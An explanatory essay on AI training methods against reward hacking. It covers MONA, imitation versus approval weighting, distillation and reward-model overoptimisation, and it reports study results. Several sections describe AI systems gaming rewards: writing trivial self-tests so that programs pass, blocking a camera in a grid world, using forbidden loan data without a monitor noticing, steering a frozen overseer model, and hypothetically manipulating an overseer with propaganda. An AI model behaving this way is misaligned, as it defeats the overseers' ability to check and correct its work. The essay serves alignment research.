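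### Hacks that take more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating is hacking in a single step. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the high reward together but not separately.

Suppose the city asks a model to run a trial bus service. The model first designs a passenger survey, whose results become its task reward, and then plans the timetable. It could propose counting passengers only at the central station during rush hour, then send every bus there at that time. This timetable would score very well on the narrow survey, but it would leave most of the city without buses and score badly on a survey of the whole line.

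Suppose the overseer rates a thorough survey 0.8 and the narrow one 0.6, because the narrow one seems a little less useful. The best timetable then scores 0.5 on the thorough survey and 1.0 on the narrow one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from both steps, so the narrow survey wins 1.6 to 1.3. MONA trains the choice of survey only on the survey's own rating, so the thorough one wins 0.8 to 0.6, even if the overseer never works out what the narrow survey was for.

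A developer using ordinary reinforcement learning could also make the thorough survey score higher by giving the survey's rating more weight. The weight would have to exceed 2.5 for the rating gap of 0.2 to outweigh the 0.5 that the narrow survey gains later. If the ratings had been 0.80 and 0.79, it would have to exceed 50. The right weight depends on how much the hack would gain, and a developer who hasn't noticed the hack can't know that. MONA optimizes each step for its own reward, so the relative weight of the two rewards doesn't affect which survey is best.

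### Two sources of foresight

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

Here r is the reward for each step, E takes the average over what might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA removes everything inside the brackets and adds the overseer's approval:

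rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The idea builds on Christiano's approval-directed agents.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe two sources of foresight in the blog post *MONA*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm traces later rewards back to the actions that led to them, whether or not anyone understands the connection. Under MONA, an action earns credit for its future effects only if the overseer predicted that they would be valuable. The model can still do things no person would do, such as working at a speed and scale that people can't match, or coming up with a new strategy and explaining to the overseer why it should work.

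The paper proves a theorem about what each objective gives a model reason to influence. A model has a "control incentive" over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. It has one exactly when a chain of causes runs from the model's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts. The design of the survey affects the trial, which affects the final score. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts that score, so the model has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has one only over the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the current approval. The model may still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, but the objective gives it no reason to prepare a trick for later.

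A second theorem compares MONA with imitation when the approval for each action equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. At every step, the model picks the action that would give the expert the highest expected reward from then on. It therefore performs at least as well as the expert, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert.

Developers can also choose a middle course by letting training count the rewards for the next M steps:

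rᴵ(1) + rᴵ(2) + … + rᴵ(M) + rᴬ(M),

leaving out the discount γ. When M is 1, this is MONA. When M covers the whole task, it is ordinary reinforcement learning. A small γ makes distant rewards fade gradually, whereas M cuts them off completely. The cut is less clean when M is greater than 1, because rewards beyond the horizon shape the model's later actions, and those actions affect the rewards inside it.

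A longer horizon usually gives a more capable model with more opportunity to hack, but not always. For example, one path might give rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in successive steps, and another −1, 10 and −100. A model that maximizes reward over one step takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. A model that maximizes reward over two steps takes the second path, because 9 is more than −9, and ends with −91. Because of such cases, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out a given class of hacks. A short-sighted model could also find a hack by chance, though they think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

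### A model that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on a two-step programming task. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether each test had a valid input and the correct expected output, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The task represents work that developers can't fully check, so they depend on the model to help define success.

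Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They trained it with each method using ten random seeds and measured its true score on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the program's reward towards the writing of the tests.

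After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary model settled on programs that returned a constant. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA but a lower true score.

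Hints of this appeared earlier, at 300 to 400 steps. Both models were writing better code by then, but on a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

The weights in the reward encouraged trivial tests. The rating of the tests had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward, so under ordinary training, shortening the program by 50 characters earned as much as raising the tests' quality from 0 to 1. A larger weight on the rating might have prevented this hack, but the developers would first have had to know about it.

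In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why MONA didn't produce trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner answered that the rater probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although nobody had told it to. The team had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone. With such a rater, trivial and thorough tests would score the same, and the outcome would depend on which kind the model already tended to write. MONA therefore needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers the honest first step, but the overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack.

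In a second two-step task, reviewing loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to use forbidden information without a monitor noticing, but MONA did not. The researchers also built an auction in which two models bid against each other. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the models colluded only briefly before bidding honestly, as they did under MONA. The researchers attributed this to problems with the training set-up and treated the result as inconclusive.

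### The camera and the boxes

Two steps are too few to show how the horizon matters, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a simulated world based on an idea by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid and is supposed to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the agent loses at most 0.5 for moving, and getting the second box in always increases its total reward.

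The researchers used the expected future reward of an agent that pushes in only one box as the approval. With a horizon of one step, the trained agent behaved as they intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took fewer moves and eventually from almost all of them. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent stayed safe at longer horizons. In real tasks, developers don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

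The researchers then added random noise to the approval, to represent an overseer who sometimes misjudges a move. A one-step agent with very noisy approval often failed at the task. Looking further ahead made up for the noise, and the agent behaved as intended at horizons of very roughly 5 to 15 steps, but at longer horizons it began hacking. Noise narrows this range by raising the minimum horizon, because the agent needs more steps to do better than its overseer's judgement, while the length of the hack stays the same. Lindner told Filan that noise did far less damage than he had expected.

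He also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. An overseer who is consistently wrong in one direction is more worrying, as when every copy of the model accepts the invented cost figure. A consistent error could favour a move towards blocking the camera every time, whereas random errors would do so only occasionally.

In further runs with no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval. This supports the researchers' view that the short horizon makes the agent safe, while approval makes it competent. They also trained small neural networks, including one that started from a policy of always blocking the camera. MONA trained it out of this habit in about as many steps as learning the task from scratch took, so the method can remove a learned hack as well as keep an agent from discovering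 one.

### From forecast to outcome

The approval in MONA must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Otherwise the later rewards that training has just excluded come back through the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues set out six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Earns credit only for steps the overseer could follow up |
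| 2. Predicts how useful the action is if the model carries on, without seeing what it does next | Can earn credit for plans the overseer understands but couldn't carry out |
| 3. Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | May earn credit for a hack that the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
| 4. Actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | Gains by nudging the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
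| 5. Lets the model finish the task in a simulator | Gains from any hack that works in the simulator |
| 6. Lets the model finish the task in reality and works back from the final reward | Has the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. Using an amplified overseer is close to the third method, because the human has to worry about whether the copies of the model report everything they predict. Lindner often imagines amplified oversight supplying the feedback for MONA.

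The team returned to the loan task to test the danger of basing approval on outcomes. They let a frozen model finish each case after the first step and used the reward it earned as approval. Training was still short-sighted, and the model being trained could not coordinate with its own later actions. It learned to steer the frozen model instead, and the forbidden information again affected the decisions. A short horizon is therefore not enough to prevent this if approval is computed from results.

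Filan noticed a subtler failure, in which the overseer foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but doesn't foresee the underhand route to it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward gives the action no extra approval, and one who foresees both the reward and the route will object. Suppose the model proposes to hire a contractor and pay it for each passenger. The overseer can predict that passenger numbers will rise without predicting that the contractor will give away free travel. Lindner thought this combination was rare, though he agreed that a prediction market could produce it. Amplification may make it more common, since it is supposed to improve the overseer's forecasts. Whether it also helps the overseer foresee the route depends on how the human splits up the question.

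### When a program has to learn what to approve

The approval in the grid world came from an agent that already knew the intended solution. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval learned from data. Two simple classifiers used the agent's situation and move to estimate the probability that it was doing the task as intended and the probability that it was hacking. The reward was the difference between the two estimates.

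| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and for perfect approval come from the original team's released results, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the full experiment. Heath did run the learned approval, but the best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run.

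In the other 88% of cases, the agent with learned approval neither hacked nor did the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so longer training might bring back competence, hacking or both. The classifiers also had to learn from examples of hacking, so somebody had to know what the hack looked like, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody knows this.

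### Move 37

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game baffled expert observers but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have forecast its value. They also accept that a model trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise it.

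Defenders of MONA argue that Go is unusual in having a perfect reward, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But a strange transit plan that yields record passenger numbers might be brilliant, or it might have corrupted the count. Overseers who don't understand the plan can't tell which, so MONA gives up the brilliant plans along with the ones that corrupt the count.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought the example was less damaging than the paper suggests. Lee Sedol and the commentators didn't dismiss the move once they saw it. In Filan's view, a good amateur would not have rated it highly, but a top professional might have. Some of AlphaGo's opening ideas were harder to appreciate, and people needed to look about ten moves ahead to see why they worked. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur.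 That would be a good test, since Go has a true score to compare with and the experiments so far provide little evidence about how much MONA reduces ability.

Lindner expects the drawback to be tolerable because judging an idea is easier than inventing one, which is the usual argument for approval. He often finds a student's research proposal excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself.

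Nobody on the team recommended MONA for the models of early 2025. Shah wrote in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post that one reason was how little serious reward hacking there was at the time. Researchers have since measured exploits in software tasks, which weakens that reason. But some of these exploits, such as editing a test file, can be done in a single step, and MONA does nothing to prevent those.

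### Single-step hacks and the size of a step

The programming experiment also had a single-step hack. The model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty on length, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to do this, because such programs are long.

The worthless transit recommendation with its invented cost figure is also a single-step hack, because the model gives it in one answer and the overseer rates it immediately. Most current training on human ratings already optimises one response at a time, which Lindner describes as "kind of MONA already". MONA therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem of overrated answers, and a developer would still need something like a KL penalty or a quantilizer.

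Farquhar and colleagues argue that turning multi-step hacks into single-step ones is still progress. If a model has 100 options at each step, an overseer of single steps has to compare 100 actions, while an overseer of ten-step plans would have to compare 10^20 plans. Long plans can also lead to situations unlike any the overseer has seen, and chaining many small actions increases the harm they can do.

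A commenter on the blog post asked whether the model would just learn to impress its judges at every step without getting anything done. Shah gave the example of an assistant booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on the menu page, but would then approve going back, and probably wouldn't repeat the mistake straight away. The assistant would be inefficient but still useful. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which seems safe and prevents silly errors. His answer is convincing for a weak assistant and occasional lapses, but less convincing when the mistakes are consistent.

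The argument also depends on how much a model can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than any that could do unacceptable damage. Lindner suggests stopping an agent after, say, an hour to check whether its approach is sound, where ordinary training might let it work for a day. For strongly superhuman models, a safe step might be very short, and nobody knows how short. Better oversight would allow longer steps, so progress in amplification would reduce the performance lost by using MONA.

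### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in general. His first objection was that having to forecast results severely handicaps the overseer. People can judge a speech far better after hearing the audience's reaction than from a draft. To train AlphaGo on approval, its developers would have had to understand the merits of each move, which Ngo thought would have delayed it by years or decades. Shah replied that somebody has to forecast anyway when results take too long to arrive, as they do for a transit system. With amplification, the overseer should also be more capable than the model, so the model could become superhuman without surpassing its overseer.

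Ngo's second argument was mathematical. For any approval function rᴬ, there is an ordinary reward with the same best policy:

R(s, a, s′) = rᴬ(s, a) − γ·max rᴬ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This reward charges each action for the best approval it makes available afterwards. In the survey example, with γ equal to 1, the thorough survey earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the narrow one earns 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. Adding the later scores of 0.5 and 1.0 gives totals of 0.8 and 0.6, the original ratings. Ngo concluded that short-sighted training doesn't in itself prevent long-term planning. If approval reflects an action's long-term value, a model that plans ahead will predict the approval better.

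Shah accepted the mathematics and agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. But he saw no reason to convert approval into such a reward. The overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit, and the conversion makes the model work that out again. His main defence was that small errors in approval matter less than small errors in reward. A slightly wrong reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring outcome, whereas an overseer who sees a model starting on something alarming will disapprove. Ngo answered that an equally attentive overseer could penalise the same behaviour through rewards.

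They also discussed a compromise in which the overseer watches a whole sequence of actions before rating each one. Ngo pointed out that if the actions had deceived the overseer by the end, all of them would get high ratings. The frozen-model experiment later supported his concern that looking at outcomes brings the incentive back.

Ngo's hardest objection concerns forecasts that are too detailed. Suppose a model writing a novel one paragraph at a time plans a book that will sell well and is full of pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, is swayed by the propaganda, and gives the paragraph a high rating. A vaguer forecast would avoid this, but Ngo doubted that an overseer could use one to train a useful model. An overseer training a model to build a rocket has to know months ahead which bolts the rocket will need, and he thought that anyone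 who could predict in that much detail could also reproduce the propaganda.

Lindner conceded to Filan that such a policy could be optimal under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because the argument assumes a model that already plans to manipulate its overseer, and nothing early in training pushes an honest model toward doing so. The grid world result partly supports him, since rough forecasts were good enough there. But those forecasts came from an agent that never blocked the camera, so they could not have included the hack.

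The safest method in the table would protect the novel in the same way. The overseer would imagine finishing the book themselves, so their forecast would not include the propaganda, and the model would get no credit for an opening that only it could continue.

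## Whether a heavy imitation weight holds a model back

A model trained with MONA doesn't learn plans whose value no overseer could have forecast. A heavy imitation weight may exclude more, because it favours only the answers the overseer would have given. Christiano expects a model that can't match its teacher to copy the wrong things, as the block-stacking robot does in *Against mimicry*. Hubinger expects imitation to be good enough, though it may need more resources than other methods by a constant factor.

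The robot shows how Christiano's worry depends on the weight. Let μ be the weight on imitation and 1 − μ the weight on a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for a collapse. The person's pile collapses in 5% of attempts, and the person never stacks slowly. Leaving out the quick stacks, which the robot can't perform, training maximises

(1 − μ)(1 − c) + 0.05μ·log c,

where c is the robot's share of collapses. The best c is 0.05μ/(1 − μ), up to a limit of 1. The robot's pile therefore collapses 0.6% of the time at μ = 0.1, 5% at μ = 0.5 and 45% at μ = 0.9. Above about 0.95, it always collapses.

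If Christiano is right, a light imitation weight does little harm but a heavy one does a lot, especially when the student is much weaker than its teacher. If Hubinger is right, a model trained mainly by imitation should approach its teacher's performance, and get closer with more data and a larger model. Most experiments on this question measure ability, usually accuracy in mathematics, so they can show whether imitation holds a model back but not whether it makes the model safer.

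### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, the closest large test of amplification, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People supervised each step by looking only at the text the model had to summarise, so they didn't have to read the whole book, which took 12 hours or more on average.

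Some of this supervision was written summaries for the model to imitate. For the rest, people chose the better of two summaries by the model. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the imitator to maximise the reward model's score, with a KL penalty. The people's choices are approval from an overseer whose helpers are copies of the model.

People read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them out of 7. The approval-trained models did significantly better than the imitators at 175 billion parameters, and their advantage was smaller at 6 billion. If larger models made imitation more competitive, one would expect the advantage to shrink with size instead, but the approval-trained models had also seen more data.

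Wu and colleagues therefore compared the methods on similar amounts of data, using the smaller model and single passages. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. After the first 10,000 demonstrations, however, adding 10,000 comparisons clearly helped more than adding another 10,000 demonstrations. A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes and a comparison about 1.8, so 10,000 of each took roughly 1,400 hours of work, against 2,200 for 20,000 demonstrations.

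Training on approval also caused problems. At one point the model strongly favoured summaries that began with a name followed by "reflects". The researchers responded by starting each round of reinforcement learning from the latest imitator instead of the best approval-trained model. Training on the upper levels of the tree gave disappointing results, and their last large model got worse for reasons they couldn't identify. One possible cause, which matters for amplification in general, is that weak helpers made the approval signal noisier. People agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

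Some errors came from splitting the book into short passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model reported this as a marriage proposal. Changing the weights would not have fixed this, because the people judging the summary saw the same short passage. The experiment also left out two parts of amplification, since a program split the book and nobody distilled the whole tree into a model that could summarise a book in one call.

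### Two kinds of imitation in InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT models learned to follow instructions from about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the final stage of training maximised

E[r − β·log(p/q)] + γ·E[log p(text)].

The first part is the usual reward with a KL penalty, where r is a reward model's score and q is the reference policy, which learned from the demonstrations. The last average is over ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. The objective therefore included two forms of imitation, with β keeping the model's answers close to the reference policy's and γ keeping the model good at predicting text.

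OpenAI added the text-prediction term because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on standard language tests. The term offset much of that loss and barely changed which answers people preferred, probably because the two goals seldom conflicted. The reward applied to answers to customers' requests, while the text-prediction term applied to ordinary documents. The robot's goals are more likely to conflict because imitation and reward apply to the same attempt.

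The reference policy's training provided some evidence against relying on the imitation loss. Its loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but OpenAI trained it for sixteen passes because further training improved both its scores from the reward model and its ratings from people.

### Lowering the weight during training

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed applied work from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing use of methods that combine imitation and reward. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, put both into one loss instead of applying them in turn,

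(1 − μ)·L_reward + μ·L_imitation,

and varied μ. Their method is called CHORD. For mathematics, the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 5,000 demonstrations from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and 20,000 problems for reinforcement learning. For tool use, where the model must call the right function with the right inputs, the student was the smaller LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct, with 500 demonstrations and 5,000 problems. A program checked the answers in both cases. The table gives the percentage correct on three sets of competition problems and on a tool-use benchmark:

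| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 46.2 |
| Imitation, one pass | 42.5 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 34.0 |
| Imitation, best version | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 69.8 |
| Reward only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 77.1 |
| Best imitation, then reward | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 76.1 |
| μ falls during training | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 77.6 |
| μ = 0.1, adjusted for each word | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 78.5 |

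The second row closely resembles the failure Christiano predicted. DeepSeek-R1's mathematical demonstrations averaged 6,132 tokens (words or parts of words), while the untrained student's answers averaged 659. After one pass of imitation, the student's answers averaged 9,966 tokens, and it got slightly fewer AMC problems right. It had learned to write at length before it learned to reason better. Further imitation corrected this in mathematics, where the best student trained by imitation outscored a student trained on reward alone. That supports Hubinger, although the researchers chose the best imitator by its test scores, which inflates its result.

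Lowering μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps earned more reward than fixing it at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.02. Fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.1 did the most damage, and even 0.02 gave no significant improvement over reward alone. A fixed weight of 0.1 was more harmful than the robot example suggests, probably because an imitation loss makes its largest changes where the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's next word, and DeepSeek-R1's long answers contain many such words.

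CHORD's other version supports this explanation. It keeps μ at 0.1 but multiplies the imitation loss for each word by p(1 − p), where p is the student's probability for that word. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The student therefore learns little from words it already expects or from words it would almost never write. This version came first in three of the table's four columns. When the researchers instead gave improbable words the most weight, in a separate comparison, AMC accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for reward alone.

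They also tried setting μ automatically, as a threshold minus the student's average reward, with a minimum of zero, but the developer still has to choose the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool-use score was 78.1%. With 0.7, imitation continued for longer and the score fell to 75.6%, below the score with reward alone.

The gap between student and teacher also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same 5,000 mathematical demonstrations to a student with 3 billion parameters, its AMC accuracy dropped from 33.1% to 22.5%, whereas reward alone raised it to 39.1%. For tool use, they replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker teacher whose style was closer to the student's, and imitation followed by reward scored 77.7% instead of 76.1%. The difference is small, but it supports Wei Dai's proposal that an overseer should simplify its demonstrations until the model can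 learn from them.

With 20,000 demonstrations instead of 5,000, the 7-billion-parameter student's AIME accuracy from imitation alone rose from 15% to about 24%, as Hubinger would expect. Adding reward still raised it further, to 33%, but his claim concerns much larger models than these.

In one experiment, a language model judged answers to medical questions, as an overseer would. The answers scored 76.8 with reward alone and 80.6 when μ was lowered during training. But the average answer grew from 685 tokens to 1,395, more than twice the length of the demonstrations. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the longer answers were better or the judge favoured length.

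### Choosing the weight for each question

A single μ treats every question alike, although the student may find one easy and another impossible. Hybrid Post-Training, the method by Lv and colleagues, instead picks reward or imitation after eight attempts at each question. Its loss is

α·L_reward + (1 − α)·L_imitation,

where, in most of the experiments, α was 0 if all eight attempts failed and 1 otherwise.

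This rule in effect lowers the imitation weight as the student improves. If the student solves a question 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 43% of cases, and it learns from the demonstration in those cases. If it solves the question 30% of the time, it learns from the demonstration in only 6% of cases. Requiring three successes before switching to reward would raise that share from 6% to 55%.

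Lv and colleagues varied this requirement for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 34.0% |
| Imitation only | 36.9% |
| Reward after at least three successes | 39.0% |
| Reward after at least two successes | 38.7% |
| Reward after at least one success | 41.9% |

Imitation helped most when it was limited to questions the student couldn't solve at all. Reward has nothing to reinforce on those questions, so demonstrations don't interfere with it. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, which solved 4.6% of the problems before training, the researchers required three successes on a question before dropping imitation. The model reached 18.2%, compared with 5.9% for imitation alone and 9.6% for reward alone. The higher threshold fits the idea that weaker students need demonstrations for longer, but the researchers did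 not report results for other thresholds on this model.

Imitation also gave models abilities that reward alone did not. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, models that had seen demonstrations solved more problems than the model trained only on reward, and the model trained with the switching method solved the most.

Outside mathematics, imitation before reward lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. On two sets of science questions, the model averaged 49.3% after imitation followed by reward, compared with 58.8% after reward alone and 62.3% with the switching method. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where their best imitator followed by reward scored 51.3% and reward alone scored 45.8%. Their student had already learned to follow instructions, which may explain the difference. Heavy imitation at the start can have effects, good or bad, that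 later reward doesn't remove.

### Good imitators that make poor starting points

Developers who train in stages often choose the imitation-trained model with the best scores and then apply reinforcement learning to it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). They trained models on about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, using various imitation losses, and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning.

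The ranking changed considerably after reinforcement learning. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, the best loss beforehand used only words to which the student already assigned high probability. Afterward, the model trained with that loss came last, below even the one that had started from ordinary imitation.

The proposed explanation is that demonstrations train the student on the steps a teacher takes through a problem, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on the steps it takes itself. Suppose a teacher begins a cost estimate by listing every depot and then handles a complicated set of exceptions correctly. Learning to begin the same way doesn't help a student that would never go on to handle the exceptions as the teacher does.

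The researchers' remedy, PEAR, weights the loss on each word by how plausible the rest of the demonstration is for the student:

w = product over all later words of (student's probability / teacher's probability).

PEAR also discounts distant words slightly and limits how far each word can change the product. One improbable word can reduce the weight by only about 8%, but fifty in a row reduce it to about 2% of its original value. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B averaged 43% accuracy on mathematics with PEAR and 39% with ordinary imitation. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 differed more from the teacher, and it averaged 39% with PEAR and 14% with ordinary imitation.

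It was important for the weights to take later words into account. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues weighted each word only by its own ratio, three of four students performed worse than after ordinary imitation. CHORD also computes its factor one word at a time, but applies it while reward is already correcting the student.

For iterated amplification, this makes it harder to judge a round of distillation by how well the new model imitates Amp(M). If reinforcement learning follows, a model with a lower imitation score might be better to keep.

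### When the teacher grades the student's own attempts

All these methods show the student finished answers written by its teacher. In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek uses to merge its experts, the teacher instead scores the student's own answers word by word. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that for a student p and a single teacher t, the loss is KL(p‖t). The student is rewarded for a word if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. To save computation, the two are usually compared only on the student's most likely words at each point.

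On-policy distillation answers part of the complaint about mimicry, because the student gets feedback on the situations it actually reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. It can also penalize serious errors more heavily. The transit model, for example, could either learn the right verdict or match the overseer's prose. Under imitation, guessing the verdict added 0.69 to the loss and clumsy prose added 3.0. Under on-policy distillation, guessing adds 1.6 if the teacher is 99% sure of the right verdict, and 3.9 if it is 99.99% sure. If clumsy prose still added 3.0, the student would learn the verdict only from the surer teacher.

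The method doesn't help the robot, because KL(p‖t) is still infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly. On-policy distillation resembles approval in that the student proposes an action and the teacher rates it, but the rating measures how likely the teacher was to do the same thing, not how good the action is.

It also requires a probability for every word, which a human overseer can't provide, so amplification would need a model that imitates Amp(M) to do the grading. The student could then copy that model's errors. Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. They treated one language model as the truth, trained a teacher to imitate it, and trained a student to imitate the teacher. With a fixed set of training answers, the student eventually moved away from the truth while still getting closer to the teacher, which they called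 teacher hacking. Generating new answers during training largely prevented it, mainly because the data became more varied.

Imitation can also hold back a student that is already better than its teacher. Researchers studying "weak-to-strong generalization" test whether a weak supervisor can still improve a stronger model. In the clearest case here of imitation capping a model, Feng and colleagues used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, and a student with 7 billion that already scored 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

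Their alternative transfers only what reinforcement learning changed in the teacher. For each word, the student's reward is

log(teacher's probability after reinforcement learning / its probability before),

with a KL penalty to keep the student near its own starting point. This works because, at the optimum under a KL penalty, that log-ratio equals the original reward divided by β, plus a constant. The 7-billion-parameter student rose to 63.1%, and Qwen3-4B, which started well above the teacher at 72.5%, rose to 77.6%.

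The transferred reward is less reliable on text the small teacher would rarely produce. Feng and colleagues found that a higher reward sometimes went with lower accuracy, and that the best KL penalty differed between students. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer gave better results than training on 6,000.

The method also transfers any error in the teacher's reward. Suppose the small teacher is the transit model trained on approval with β = 0.05, which learned to favour the invented cost figure. A more careful student initially gives the sound recommendation 50% of the time, the better one 49.99% and the worthless one 0.01%. If the student adopts the teacher's whole change, it gives the better recommendation 97% of the time, and its average true value rises from 0.70 to 0.79. But it also gives the worthless one 1.1% of the time, about a hundred times as often as before.

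## How far approval can be pushed before the overseer is fooled

A heavy imitation weight can keep a model near its teacher's level, which gives developers a reason to put more weight on approval. In the transit example, true value rose and then collapsed while approval kept rising. A real developer sees only the approval, so researchers need a setting where they also know the true value to find the point at which it starts to fall.

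### A gold judge and its copies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, created such a setting by using a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its score for an answer as the answer's true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer in a pair the gold model scored higher. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

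The gold score rose, peaked and fell under both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score follows

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how much optimisation helps at the start, and b how fast the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Best-of-n sampling does best at d = a/2b and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gain vanishes at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per question, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

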